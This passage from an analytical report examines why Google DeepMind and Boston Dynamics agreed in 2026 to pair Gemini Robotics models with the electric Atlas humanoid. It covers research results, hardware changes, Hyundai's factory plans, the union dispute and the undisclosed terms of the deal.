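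RT-2 used much the same robot data as RT-1, but its developers started with a vision-language model and kept training it on web data alongside the demonstrations. In about 6,000 trials, it did no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks but succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The best version succeeded more than three times as often on instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or pushing a drink can to a person with glasses. To do these tasks, which nobody had demonstrated, RT-2 combined a movement from the kitchen demonstrations with what it had learned about numbers and glasses from the web.

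Brohan and colleagues also trained a version of RT-2 with 5 billion parameters on robot data alone, without the web training. It performed so badly that they didn't try this with the largest model. This is some of the best evidence that AI was the missing part, because such vision-language models were not available in 2017. If Google had kept Boston Dynamics and collected more demonstrations, it would still have had nothing like RT-2.

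RT-2 could pick up and place objects it had never handled, but its web training taught it no physical skills beyond those in the demonstrations. If no demonstration had included turning a screwdriver, the model might have recognised a screwdriver and chosen the right one for the job, but been unable to use it.

RT-1 also weakens the argument a little, because it was tiny by the standards of 2022 and Brohan and colleagues attribute much of its ability to the data. A patient owner that started collecting kitchen demonstrations in 2017 would probably have had a robot that followed a few hundred simple instructions some years before 2022. That robot would have been useless outside familiar surroundings, but better than anything Google had at the time.

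### What Gemini Robotics could do in 2025

To train the first Gemini Robotics models, Google DeepMind spent a year recording teleoperated demonstrations on a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots, which are tabletop machines with two arms and simple grippers. It collected thousands of hours of data covering thousands of tasks, and added web documents, computer code, pictures and video.

| What Google DeepMind tested in March 2025 | Extra demonstrations | Success rate |
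|---|---|---|
| 20 short tasks from the training data | None | Over 80% on half the tasks |
| 6 long or delicate tasks | 2,000 to 5,000 per task | 79% on average |
| 8 short tasks taken from the long ones | Up to 100 per task | Over 70% on seven tasks |
| Tasks on a different two-armed robot, made by Franka | A small amount | 63% on average |

The first three rows come from ALOHA 2 robots. The long tasks included folding a paper fox and packing a lunch bag. Packing the lunch takes more than two minutes, and the robot has to slide bread into a narrow plastic bag and zip it shut. It packed the lunch correctly in all 20 trials, which is impressive, but 20 trials are too few for a factory to rely on. A robot that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 trials without a mistake.

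Comparisons like those for RT-2 show that the ability required both general knowledge and robot data. When Google DeepMind trained a model from scratch on the demonstrations of a long task, without first giving it the year of varied robot data, it failed every time on all six tasks. The ER model had plenty of general knowledge but no training on robot movements. It controlled a real ALOHA 2 by writing computer code, and succeeded in an average of only 25% of attempts at three tasks. It never managed to fold a dress. After the researchers put ten demonstrations into its instructions, the average rose to 65%. In 2017, Google had neither models with enough general knowledge nor enough robot data.

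The third row of the table matters most to a carmaker. Google DeepMind's 100 demonstrations took between 15 minutes and an hour, so one operator could record enough for 50 new parts in less than two weeks, while an engineer might spend two years programming them. But a robot that handles 1,000 parts a day with a 70% success rate would fail 300 times a day, so somebody would still have to spend time making it reliable.

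Another benchmark tested how well the model handled changes. About a fifth of its 85 tasks repeated familiar conditions, and the rest changed the scene, the wording of the instruction or the movement required. In the grapes task, the researchers changed the lighting and background, added other objects, misspelled the instruction and translated it into Spanish. In other tasks, they moved the objects or replaced a dress with one in a different size. Gemini Robotics did better in every category than two other leading methods trained on the same robot data. However, the headline results are "progress scores", which give a robot credit for completing part of a task.

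*Gemini Robotics* also reports early work on Apollo, the American company Apptronik's full-size humanoid robot, which has five-fingered hands. After extra training on data from Apollo, the model could pack a lunch bag. This was the first sign that the Gemini Robotics models might suit a robot like Atlas, but it was evidence only about using arms and hands, because packing a bag at a table doesn't involve carrying anything across a room.

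### Skills that one robot learns from another

A demonstration on one robot is not much use to another without translation. Reaching for the same cup takes different joint movements on an ALOHA arm, a Franka arm and a humanoid, and each robot's cameras capture the cup from a different position. Robotics researchers call a particular robot body an embodiment, and for years most of them collected data for one embodiment at a time.

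The RT-1 project included an early test of sharing data between different types of robot. Brohan and colleagues took 209,000 successful grasps from the 2018 experiment in which Google's arms had learned on their own to lift objects out of bins. Those arms, made by Kuka, looked and moved differently from the Everyday Robots machines. A model trained only on the Kuka data never succeeded when it controlled an Everyday Robots machine. One trained only on the kitchen demonstrations succeeded at 22% of bin-picking tasks, and one trained on both succeeded at 39%. Adding the Kuka data lowered the success rate on kitchen tasks by only two percentage points. The result is encouraging, although a robot that fails at bin-picking 61% of the time is far from useful.

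*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) applied the idea to the whole field. Researchers at 21 institutions pooled more than 1 million recorded robot movements from 22 types of robot. The recordings came from 60 datasets, according to the review *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023). Most laboratories could never have collected so much themselves. But the robots were arms of various kinds, so the collection contained little that would help a humanoid coordinate its arms with the rest of its body.

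In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced what the company calls motion transfer. This change to the model's architecture and training is meant to align data from different robots and extract what their movements have in common. For example, opening a drawer means gripping a knob and pulling it straight back, whichever robot arm does it. The company describes the method only in outline, so outsiders have to judge it by its results.

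Google DeepMind trained the new model on data from ALOHA, Apollo and two-armed Franka robots, and the same version controlled all three. The researchers tested whether each robot could use skills that appeared only in another robot's data. The Franka robots had practised hanging tools on a vertical panel, while almost all the ALOHA data came from table tops. An ALOHA robot then had to hang up tape and headphones, which nobody had demonstrated on an ALOHA. There were 10 such tasks for ALOHA, 11 for the Franka robots and 7 for Apollo. Apollo's tasks included pushing a door open and putting a block in a drawer, using skills from the ALOHA data. All three robots completed some of their tasks, while models trained on a single robot's data did poorly.

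The researchers then compared three versions of the model to separate the effect of motion transfer from the effect of more data. One learned from a single robot's data, one from all three robots' data without motion transfer, and one from all three with it. The results depended on how much data each robot already had. Adding other robots' data did little for ALOHA, which had the most, until the researchers also used motion transfer. The Franka robots had a moderate amount and gained from both. Apollo had the least and gained the most from the other robots' data, but motion transfer added less. Google DeepMind suspects that motion transfer is less effective when two robots are very different.

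Atlas would probably be in the same position as Apollo, the robot most like it. The technique that Google DeepMind presents as its breakthrough had its weakest effect on Apollo, even though a humanoid new to the Gemini Robotics models has hardly any data of its own and should benefit a great deal from what other robots have done. Google DeepMind would still need many demonstrations on Atlas itself, which is one reason a model maker would want a close partnership rather than just sell access to its software.

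The scores also include partial credit. In several of Apollo's packing tasks, a robot gets half marks for putting the wrong object in the bag, so one that always chose the wrong object would score 50%, although a factory would count every attempt as a mistake. Google DeepMind also publishes success rates, which show that the robots sometimes completed a task that had been demonstrated only on another robot. The tasks it lists for Apollo are picking, placing, pushing and wiping within reach of where it stands. None of them tests whether the model can direct a humanoid that has to walk, carry a load and use its hands in the same job.

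### Longer jobs need a planner

Sorting car parts involves hundreds of small decisions in a row, and VLAs are weakest at long jobs. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, attributes this weakness to the fact that developers train VLAs mostly on short recordings, and that training a vision-language model to produce movements often damages its ability to reason.

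One way Gemini Robotics 1.5 addresses this problem is that its VLA can generate a short text instruction before the robot moves, such as to pick up the water bottle with the right hand. In one test, the bottle slipped and landed near Apollo's left hand, and the model's next instruction was to pick it up with the left hand. The hydraulic Atlas could not have improvised a recovery like that, because its engineers had to prepare its behaviours in advance.

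For harder jobs, the ER model acts as a planner. It breaks a request into steps, passes them to the VLA one at a time and uses the cameras to check whether each step worked. Google DeepMind tested this on eight long tasks, including sorting rubbish by rules the planner had to look up on the web. It compared the ER model with an ordinary Gemini model in the same role.

| Cause of failure | Ordinary Gemini model as planner | ER model as planner |
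|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. When the ER model controlled the task, planning errors were no longer the largest cause of failure, and failed movements caused just as many. The tests used ALOHA and Franka robots, not the humanoid.

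Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the parts of such a system, mostly in a simulated version of ALOHA. The planner did better when it reasoned step by step, but a small planner that did so was about as good as a large one. A larger VLA was clearly better than a smaller one. Extra training on the exact simulated environment made the small VLA worse at long tasks, probably because it became less able to follow instructions with slightly different wording. Training a general model for a specific factory job can therefore make the robot worse at following its planner's instructions.

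### The shortage of robot data

The usual objection is that robots cannot learn as language models did, because the web has no comparable supply of data on robot movements. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that scarce data and limited hardware force most research into simplified laboratory settings. They say the field "remains in its infancy". They want models, data and robots to improve together, which is roughly the purpose of a partnership between a model maker and a robot maker.

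Robot demonstrations are slow to collect. RT-1's 130,000 demonstrations work out at about 590 per robot per month, or 27 per working day. The robots were often used for other work, and people have since become faster at teleoperation, but every demonstration still requires a robot, a person to operate it and somebody to put the objects back. A language model, by contrast, can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons.

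*Gemini Robotics 1.5* replies that a model which learns from many kinds of robots can use data from the whole robotics community, so no single robot needs a huge dataset of its own. The tests on hanging up tools and opening doors support this, as does the earlier result with the Kuka arms. Simulation also helps. When Brohan and colleagues added simulated practice with objects the real robot had never handled, its success rate with the real objects rose from 23% to 87%. Google DeepMind also plans to train on videos of people, which are far more plentiful than recordings of robots.

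So far, shared data have made robots more versatile but no more dexterous. Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 1.5 was only as dexterous as the previous version, and hopes to improve this with reinforcement learning and other methods. Limited dexterity is a serious problem in car assembly, where a robot may have to push a clip into place with the right force and an error of a few millimetres can ruin the part. It matters less for sorting parts into racks, the first job Hyundai has planned for Atlas.

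The reply to the objection is therefore good enough to justify a research partnership, though not yet a promise to customers. In 2017 there was no obvious way to give a humanoid general skills, however much anyone spent. By late 2025 there was a method that had worked on several robots and improved with more data, and more money and robots could reduce the main remaining obstacle.

The dates fit this account well. RT-2 appeared in July 2023, the year before Boston Dynamics announced its plans for a commercial humanoid. Gemini Robotics 1.5, the first of these models to control a humanoid without extra training for that robot, appeared about three months before the partnership. The two companies had probably started talking by then, so this model may have confirmed their plans more than it prompted them.

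However, better AI explains only why Google DeepMind would want to work on humanoids again. It was already working on one, Apollo, when it chose to add Atlas, so its reason for adding Atlas must have involved the robot itself or the company that now owned it.

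## The case that the robot and its new owner made it possible

In 2016 Atlas was hydraulic and not for sale, and Google had no factory for it to work in. Ten years later Boston Dynamics was building an electric Atlas for industrial customers, and Hyundai planned to put about 25,000 of them in its car plants. On this view, the change in the AI models matters less than it seems. Google DeepMind already had models that could control a humanoid's arms, but it lacked a robot that somebody could manufacture in quantity and a company with work for it to do.

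### From oil to electric motors

In a hydraulic robot, a pump forces oil through hoses at high pressure, and valves let it into cylinders at the joints. The advantage is that even a small piston can exert a large force. The force is the pressure multiplied by the piston's area, so oil at 200 times atmospheric pressure pushes a 5-square-centimetre piston with about 10,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a tonne.

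That strength depends on pressurised oil, which can leak. Boston Dynamics' April 2024 film marking the hydraulic Atlas's retirement shows fluid gushing out in several accidents, as Drives & Controls noted. Leaks are easy to clean up in a laboratory, but in a car plant they could make people slip and spoil parts. The pump also uses power and makes noise while the robot is standing still, and noise had already put off the company's military customers. Zhang reported in *Top US-based humanoid robotics firm pivots to China-dominated all-electric tech race* that the electric design would be quieter, more efficient, cheaper to run and less likely to break down.

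Electric motors are also easier to control precisely. To a good approximation, the turning force at an electric joint is

torque = *k* × current × gear ratio,

where *k* is a constant for the motor. If *k* is 0.1 newton-metres per amp, a current of 20 amps through a 50:1 gear gives 100 newton-metres. Ignoring friction and the arm's own weight, that is enough to hold 17 kilograms at a distance of 60 centimetres. A controller can set the current directly. In a hydraulic joint it sets a valve, and the resulting force also depends on the oil's temperature and pressure and on friction in the seals. This matters for reinforcement learning too, because a simulated electric motor behaves more like the real one, so a controller trained in simulation is more likely to work on the robot.

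Robert Playter said in IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas* that Boston Dynamics learned from Spot that it could build light electric motors strong and responsive enough for a legged robot. The company then designed more compact motors for the electric prototype, which he said was stronger than the hydraulic Atlas.

Google already had the beginnings of the electric technology, which weakens the case a little. The all-electric prototype that led to Spot dates from while Google owned Boston Dynamics. Atlas's hydraulic drive explains why it was not a product in 2016, but an owner willing to wait could eventually have had an electric version.

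### What changed in the production Atlas

The electric prototype, which stood 1.75 metres tall and weighed 90 kilograms, was still a research robot. The production version that Boston Dynamics (2026) unveiled in January is 1.9 metres tall, can reach 2.3 metres and has 56 degrees of freedom. It can lift 50 kilograms briefly and 30 kilograms repeatedly.

Lifting that much requires balance as well as strong motors. Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026) gives the production Atlas's weight as 90 kilograms, the same as the humanoid in the earlier balance example. If it held a 30-kilogram part 60 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass would move forward by (30 × 60) ÷ 120, or 15 centimetres, which is past the toe of a 25-centimetre foot. The robot therefore has to hold heavy parts close or lean back as it lifts, and Boston Dynamics had spent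 decades learning to control that kind of movement.

For a factory, though, the more important changes are in how Boston Dynamics makes and repairs the robot. In *Trends in Robotics*, a discussion among the company's hardware designers, Atlas hardware lead Chris Thorne describes a body built around two types of actuator (a motor with its gears and electronics), with about 10 of one and 13 of the other. Older robots had different actuators in different joints, but the new actuators are powerful and compact enough for the same type to fit a hip or an ankle. Thorne says they perform two to five times as well as anything the company could buy, depending on the measure.

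Using so few types makes the robot cheaper and more reliable because each type is made and tested in large numbers. At 23 actuators a robot, Hyundai's 25,000 robots would need 575,000 actuators in only two designs, a sensible order for a car-parts maker such as Hyundai Mobis, which will supply them. Engineers also find faults sooner because each robot they build tests 10 actuators of one design and 13 of the other. The disadvantage is that changing one design affects the whole body. Making an actuator slightly longer, for example, adds to the robot's height in several places.

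Atlas's left and right arms are identical, as are its legs, so a factory can keep one spare arm that fits either side. A technician can replace a limb in under five minutes and repair the old one later. According to CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*, no wires cross the rotating joints. This removes a common cause of failure, because wires that bend with a joint eventually break. Metal fins cool the actuators, and the only fan is in the head. The designers left gaps of at least an inch where a joint might otherwise trap someone's fingers.

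All this is a great improvement on the hydraulic Atlas of 2015, which ran for hours or at most days before something broke. But Boston Dynamics gave no failure rate when it launched the new robot, and frequent failures would mean a lot of work even if each repair were quick. If each of 1,000 robots needed a new limb once a month, technicians would be changing more than 30 a day.

The battery lasts about four hours. When it runs low, the robot walks to a charging station and swaps the battery in under three minutes, according to The Decoder. It carries two batteries, so it can stay on while it swaps one. Six swaps a day would take less than 18 minutes. If each robot had to charge for an hour after every four hours of work, Hyundai would need five robots to do the work of four. The designers considered fast charging but rejected it, partly because a whole fleet would draw too much power at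 once. Hyundai eventually wants to use the robots in general assembly, where the line hardly ever stops.

Carscoops puts the price at $130,000 and reports that Hyundai expects to earn it back within two years. Whether it can depends heavily on how many shifts the robot works each day, and therefore on the battery swaps. On one shift, the robot would work about 4,000 hours in two years and would have to save $32.50 an hour to cover the purchase price alone. On three shifts, it would have to save about $11 an hour. If it works at half a person's speed, the labour it replaces must cost twice as much, $65 an hour on one shift or about $22 on three. Maintenance, software and supervision would add to these figures.

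### Hyundai as the first customer

An owner with factories can buy and train early robots itself. At $130,000 each, 25,000 robots would cost $3.25 billion, about 25 times Boston Dynamics' reported revenue for 2025. Google could have financed Atlas's development, but it could not have provided a market of that size for a robot that handles car parts. Hyundai can also train robots in its plants before they are good enough to sell to other companies. When Boston Dynamics introduced the electric prototype, it named Hyundai as the first testing ground.

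However, payments between Hyundai companies do not add to the group's profit, so the plan makes money only if the robots save the factories more than they cost.

| Date | Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Electric prototype sorts roof racks at the Georgia plant | Done |
| June to September 2026 | Training centre opens in Georgia | In full operation |
| 2027 | Training centre moves to a building about ten times as large | Planned |
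| 2028 | Atlas begins parts sequencing; capacity for 30,000 robots a year | Planned |
| 2029 | Atlas may start at Kia's Georgia plant | Possible |
| 2030 | Atlas begins assembling components | Planned |

Sequencing means arranging parts in the order the assembly line will need them. In the roof-rack trial, the robot sorted parts without a person controlling it. Zack Jackowski, who then ran the Atlas programme, described it as the robot's first real work outside the laboratory, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026). The trial is better evidence than the stage show in Las Vegas three months later, where an engineer piloted the prototype remotely (WBUR, 2026). But the trial covered only one family of parts, and film of the robot practising doesn't show how often it drops them.

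The training centre, which Hyundai calls the Robot Metaplant Application Center, began a pilot in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) lists its first tasks as preparing materials and sorting parts into sequence. A documentary filmed there also shows Atlas lifting wheels and tyres and working beside another Atlas. Trainers teleoperate the robots, according to *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (凤凰网, 2026), so at least some of the activity is people recording demonstrations.

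Hyundai Motor Group claimed in January that people could teach Atlas most tasks in under a day, but under its own timetable the robot needs about two years at a training centre before its first regular job. Teaching the robot to do a task at all is evidently much quicker than making it reliable enough for factory work.

Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) and Crowe describe all 30,000 robots a year from the planned factory as humanoids. Hyundai's announcement refers only to "robot units", and Boston Dynamics' to robots, so the total may include Spot and Stretch. The figure is also the factory's capacity, and Hyundai could build fewer. At full capacity, the factory could make the 25,000 Atlas robots in ten months, after which it would need outside customers or other robots to build.

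The factory does not seem to exist yet. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) reported on 1 October that Hyundai had built it, but nine days earlier a Hyundai official had told Lee that the group was still planning it. The official is more likely to be right. For now, Boston Dynamics makes the robots near Boston, and the June plan for its new building in Waltham includes more room for manufacturing. The Korea Daily also reports that Boston Dynamics cut the cost of some components by 60% to 80% between the prototype and the product, which is encouraging, though the figure does not cover the whole robot.

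The company is also looking beyond cars. On 17 November, The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported that Atlas was going to a semiconductor factory for its first real-world test there. The test is slightly ahead of schedule, since Boston Dynamics had planned to add customers in early 2027. As of December 2026, neither Hyundai nor Boston Dynamics has announced a regular production job for Atlas.

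### The union's response

Hyundai's workers in South Korea took the plan seriously enough to fight it. After the January launch, their union said that Atlas would not take over any job without the workers' agreement. By June it was preparing to use a strike to press for job guarantees, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). It also wanted production workers paid a fixed salary instead of hourly wages, so that they would not earn less if robots reduced their hours.

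A partial strike followed in July, and the first full-day strike in ten years came later. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the union stopped work for a total of 60 hours in 2026, and that Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. Hyundai's own estimate was more than 1 trillion won, according to *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026). The higher figure is about 42 million won per vehicle, a plausible price for a car, while the lower one is about 18 million. Hyundai may have counted only part of the stoppage.

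The union was negotiating over pay and the retirement age as well as robots, and nobody can say how much of the strike Atlas caused. The tentative agreement of 25 August included a 100,000 won rise in monthly base pay. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reported that the agreement was subject to a members' vote six days later. Hyundai also agreed to share information about new projects with the union and to hire 500 production workers over two years. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, interpret the hiring as a trade in which the company gets room to automate and the workers get some job security.

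Management replies that robots create work as well as replace it. Hyundai's vice chair, Chang Jae-hoon, has argued that the company will still need people to run, train and maintain its robots, according to 凤凰网. Playter made the same point on American television. This is true, but the two-year payback depends on the robots saving a good deal of labour. If each robot needed its own full-time attendant, Hyundai would save hardly anything. The union is therefore right to expect fewer jobs on the tasks Atlas takes over, even if the group employs more people elsewhere.

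This dispute probably won't delay the first deployment, because the Korean union doesn't represent workers in Georgia. It matters more for Hyundai's target of 25,000 robots, which the company can reach only by putting them in many of its plants. At Kia, the union has asked for a dedicated body to protect workers' rights as AI spreads. An owner with factories provides a ready market for robots, but its workers can stop production, a problem Google never faced with Atlas.

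### Pressure from other robot makers

When Google bought Boston Dynamics, few companies were building humanoids. By 2025, investors were putting as much as $4.6 billion a year into humanoid developers, according to a Forbes estimate quoted in The Robot Report. Playter believed that Boston Dynamics still led technically but could fall behind Chinese rivals "simply through the scale of investment".

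China was already ahead in the number of robots shipped. AgiBot, a Chinese company, had shipped more than 5,100 by its American debut in January 2026, according to a Robot Report headline. That is roughly ten times as many as Boston Dynamics deployed in 2025, though AgiBot's figure appears to be a running total and may include robots that are not humanoids. Shipping figures also don't show whether the robots are doing useful work. Playter complained to Crowe that most competitors were staging demonstrations or selling robots as platforms, "hoping someone else solves the applications". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Boston Dynamics had faced the same problem with Spot, which it launched before it knew what customers would use it for. It took years to settle on industrial inspection.

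Tesla is the rival most like Hyundai, since it also has car factories where it can try out its own humanoid. But Tesla also develops its own AI, so it has less reason to want Google DeepMind's models. Hyundai had the factories and the robot but no comparable AI laboratory, and it could not wait ten years to build one while its competitors were already shipping robots.

### Would the robot be worth buying without general learning?

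If Boston Dynamics had the production Atlas and Hyundai's factories in 2026 but only the programming methods of 2016, Playter's remarks suggest that few customers would want the robot. In the 2024 interview, he said that a single repetitive task would rarely justify such a complex robot, and that nobody had yet proved a humanoid could pick up any one of a thousand different parts. At the January launch, he told Crowe that the remaining work was "difficult because the tasks vary so much", and that AI was the answer.

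Hyundai's Georgia plant has nearly 1,500 employees and more than 1,000 industrial robots. *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* (Hansen, 2026) reports that vehicles take shape at many stages with nobody in sight, while people still do crucial jobs elsewhere. Conventional robots already do much of the work that repeats exactly. An ordinary arm bolted to the floor could take on another such job without having to balance, so Atlas has to justify its price on the jobs that are left.

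The cost of programming supports the same point. In the earlier example, an engineer needed about two years to program a robot for 50 parts. If that engineer costs $150,000 a year, the software for one robot costs $300,000, more than twice the price of the robot. Hyundai would need to pay this only once, though, because Boston Dynamics can copy a task from one Atlas to the whole fleet, and it could copy a hand-written program just as easily. Spread over 100 robots that all handle the same 50 parts, the cost is only $3,000 each. A non-learning Atlas might therefore be worth buying for a few large, stable jobs, but it would be a poor choice for the many smaller jobs where only two or three robots do the same thing and the parts change with every new car model.

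The hardware also depends on progress in AI. Boston Dynamics' designers say they had to guess in 2026 which behaviours would be possible in 2028 and 2030, and build a body to suit those behaviours. For example, they kept two handles on the robot's back, although these block some of its cameras, because they expected software to deal with the blind spots. If machine learning improves more slowly than they expect, the robot will perform worse than they intended, although its replaceable limbs should make design mistakes easier to correct.

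Better hardware also helps the models learn and makes them more useful. The hydraulic Atlas would have needed frequent repairs during any long period of practice. An electric robot that rarely breaks and changes its own battery can collect far more data, and a training centre full of real car parts is a better place to collect it than a laboratory. As the models improve, Hyundai can give the robot more jobs.

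The dates don't show whether the new robot or general learning mattered more, because the electric prototype appeared only nine months after Google's RT-2 model. They do suggest that Hyundai's ownership doesn't deserve most of the credit. Hyundai had controlled Boston Dynamics for almost three years before Boston Dynamics announced a commercial humanoid, and Hyundai had its factories the whole time. Without general learning, Hyundai could perhaps have found work for a few hundred of the new robots, but it could hardly have planned for 25,000.

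## What the January 2026 agreement says and what each side wants from it

Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind announced their agreement on 5 January 2026 at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas, during Hyundai's press presentation. They aimed to integrate Gemini Robotics models with the production version of the Atlas robot. Boston Dynamics said joint research would begin "in the coming months" at both companies and cover a wide variety of industrial tasks, starting with car making. Google DeepMind would also receive a fleet of Atlas robots, sharing the 2026 output with Hyundai's training centre.

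The agreement is a plan for research. Neither company promised a product, a level of performance or a date by which Gemini would run Atlas in a factory. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, spoke of exploring "what's possible" with the robot. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs work on Atlas's behaviour at Boston Dynamics, said the company "needed a partner" to help it develop new kinds of vision-language-action (VLA) models for such a complex machine.

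### The terms the companies kept private

The announcement gives no end date and no figure for what either company pays the other, if anything. The companies also didn't disclose whether Google DeepMind buys or borrows the robots, whether either side may do the same work with a competitor, or who owns the data and the trained models.

Ownership of the data could matter more than the price. For example, an operator at Google DeepMind might record 100 demonstrations of Atlas putting a bracket into a rack. If Google DeepMind is allowed to train its general models on the recordings, Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, which competes with Atlas, could later gain the same skill. Motion transfer is designed to share skills between robot bodies in this way. If only Boston Dynamics may use the recordings, Google DeepMind gains much less from the work.

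Boston Dynamics has a similar worry about the model. If Google DeepMind owns it and then ends the agreement or raises the price, Boston Dynamics would have to teach another company's model the same jobs. It would have to start again unless it had kept the recordings, which would let it retrain fairly quickly.

Hyundai has bargaining power too, because data from its factories will go to the training centre. According to Crowe, a vice president in Hyundai's manufacturing division told the CES audience that no company had more real-world data. That claim is hard to check, and a car plant's existing records contain few of the robot movements that a VLA learns from. Still, Google DeepMind would have trouble getting realistic factory tasks on this scale elsewhere. Nobody has said how much of Hyundai's data Google DeepMind will get.

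Later events partly clarify the missing term on exclusivity. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) thanked Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, a German robot maker, as partners. The agreement therefore doesn't stop Google DeepMind from working with other companies that make humanoids. It could still stop Boston Dynamics from selling Atlas with another company's model, although there is no sign of such a clause.

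### From owner to research partner

Crowe's headline says the two companies "reunite". Google once owned Boston Dynamics, but the division of costs makes the word "return" fit this agreement less well.

| | Google as owner, 2013 to 2017 | Google DeepMind as partner, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries at Boston Dynamics | Google's responsibility | Boston Dynamics and its shareholders pay |
| Developing and building Atlas | Google's responsibility, less any research contracts | Boston Dynamics and its shareholders pay |
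| Boston Dynamics' losses | Google's | Its shareholders' |
| Choice of products and customers | Google could decide | Boston Dynamics and Hyundai decide |
| Gain if Boston Dynamics becomes more valuable | All Google's | Nothing from shares |

Boston Dynamics lost about $394 million in 2025. If Google DeepMind bought 20 production Atlas robots at the reported price of $130,000 each, it would spend $2.6 million, less than 1% of that loss. Its researchers and computers cost far more than 20 robots, but it would need most of that staff and computing anyway to develop Gemini Robotics.

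Jonathan Rosenberg's 2015 complaint would hardly apply to a commitment of this size, so the partnership is poor evidence that Google has changed its mind about owning a robot company. It does suggest that Google DeepMind wants to work with this robot.

The January agreement extended a working relationship that was at least nine months old. In March 2025, Google DeepMind named Boston Dynamics as one of the outside testers of its first ER model, which plans a robot's steps.

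When Google sold Boston Dynamics, it lost the power to choose what the robot is for. Larry Page had wanted a robot for the home. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Crowe at CES that putting humanoids in homes first was "the wrong strategy", because they cost too much, could do too little and had no safety standards to meet. He did look forward to a robot that could help him out of bed in 20 years. Google DeepMind can't overrule him as an owner could have, so it has to accept factories first or pursue the home with another company's robot.

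### One model for many makers' robots

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told WIRED that he envisaged Gemini as a software layer for robots, much as Android became one for phones, according to The Decoder. Google DeepMind's page for *Gemini Robotics* now describes it as the "intelligence layer to power any kind of robot".

Google DeepMind benefits from working with several robot makers rather than tying itself to one, partly because a general model costs roughly the same to develop however many robots use it. If development cost $200 million a year, that would be $8,000 a year for each of the 25,000 Atlas robots that Hyundai plans to use, but only $2,000 each if spread over 100,000 robots from several makers. Data from each additional kind of robot can also improve the model for the others.

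A robot maker also benefits from this arrangement because it gets new models it could hardly afford to develop alone. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, then in November released the version that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model.

But Boston Dynamics has to share Google DeepMind as a supplier with its competitors. Apptronik was Google DeepMind's main humanoid partner before Atlas arrived, and Google joined its $350 million funding round in February 2025. The amount Google invested isn't public. If Apptronik's Apollo and Atlas end up competing for the same factory, Google will have a stake in Apptronik but not in Boston Dynamics. That gives Boston Dynamics a reason to be careful about what it shares, though Google stands to gain more from a model that works on every humanoid than from one investment.

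Other developers, including Boston Dynamics' rivals, can use some of the same software without a partnership. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, it made the ER model, the planner, available to outside developers through Google AI Studio, its public development service, and limited the VLAs to early-access partners. The partnership can add early access to the VLA and a team of researchers to adapt it to Atlas.

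The comparison with Android is weak in at least two ways. Phones have similar touchscreens and processors, so the same program runs on most of them, but robots differ in their joints, hands and cameras. Google DeepMind is also still testing whether Gemini's intelligence works in the real world, according to Rogers in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*. Parada says the small model that runs on the robot itself usually needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. Atlas has many more joints and can fall over, so it will probably need far more examples.

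The other difference is how Google would make money. It earns money from Android largely through searches, advertising and app sales. A robot sorting brackets produces none of these, so robot makers or their customers would presumably have to pay for the model itself. If so, Hyundai has a good reason to keep more than one supplier available, because a carmaker with 25,000 robots running on one company's model would be in a weak position to negotiate a renewal.

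Google DeepMind also needed a second humanoid, besides Apollo, to test whether its models were as general as it hoped. A model that controls only one company's humanoid is in practice part of that company's product. The partnership also gave DeepMind access to Boston Dynamics engineers who understood whole-body movement, a weakness of the Gemini models at the time. Parada writes that before Gemini Robotics 2, the models had controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for tasks at a table.

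### What Boston Dynamics had already tried

Boston Dynamics also had other AI partners. Its *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an October 2024 agreement to work with the Toyota Research Institute on general-purpose humanoids. The institute, which belongs to Hyundai's competitor Toyota, contributed its large behaviour models. These learn from demonstrations of many tasks and, much like a VLA, turn images and instructions into movements.

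In August 2025, the partners showed what this could do. Operators had controlled the electric prototype remotely to record demonstrations, and the team trained a single model of about 450 million parameters on such data. The model took in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and a written instruction, and it controlled the robot's whole body, including the feet.

In the main test, the robot cleared a cart and a bin of spare parts for Spot, a robot dog. It folded Spot's legs and put them on a shelf, pulled out a low bin for the face plates, and stepped, turned and squatted as needed. Researchers interfered by closing the lid of a box or sliding the box across the floor, and the robot adjusted. The team could also play back the learned movements at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the demonstrations without much effect on performance. However, the best-known evidence for all this is a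 film of a successful run, which doesn't show how often the robot fails.

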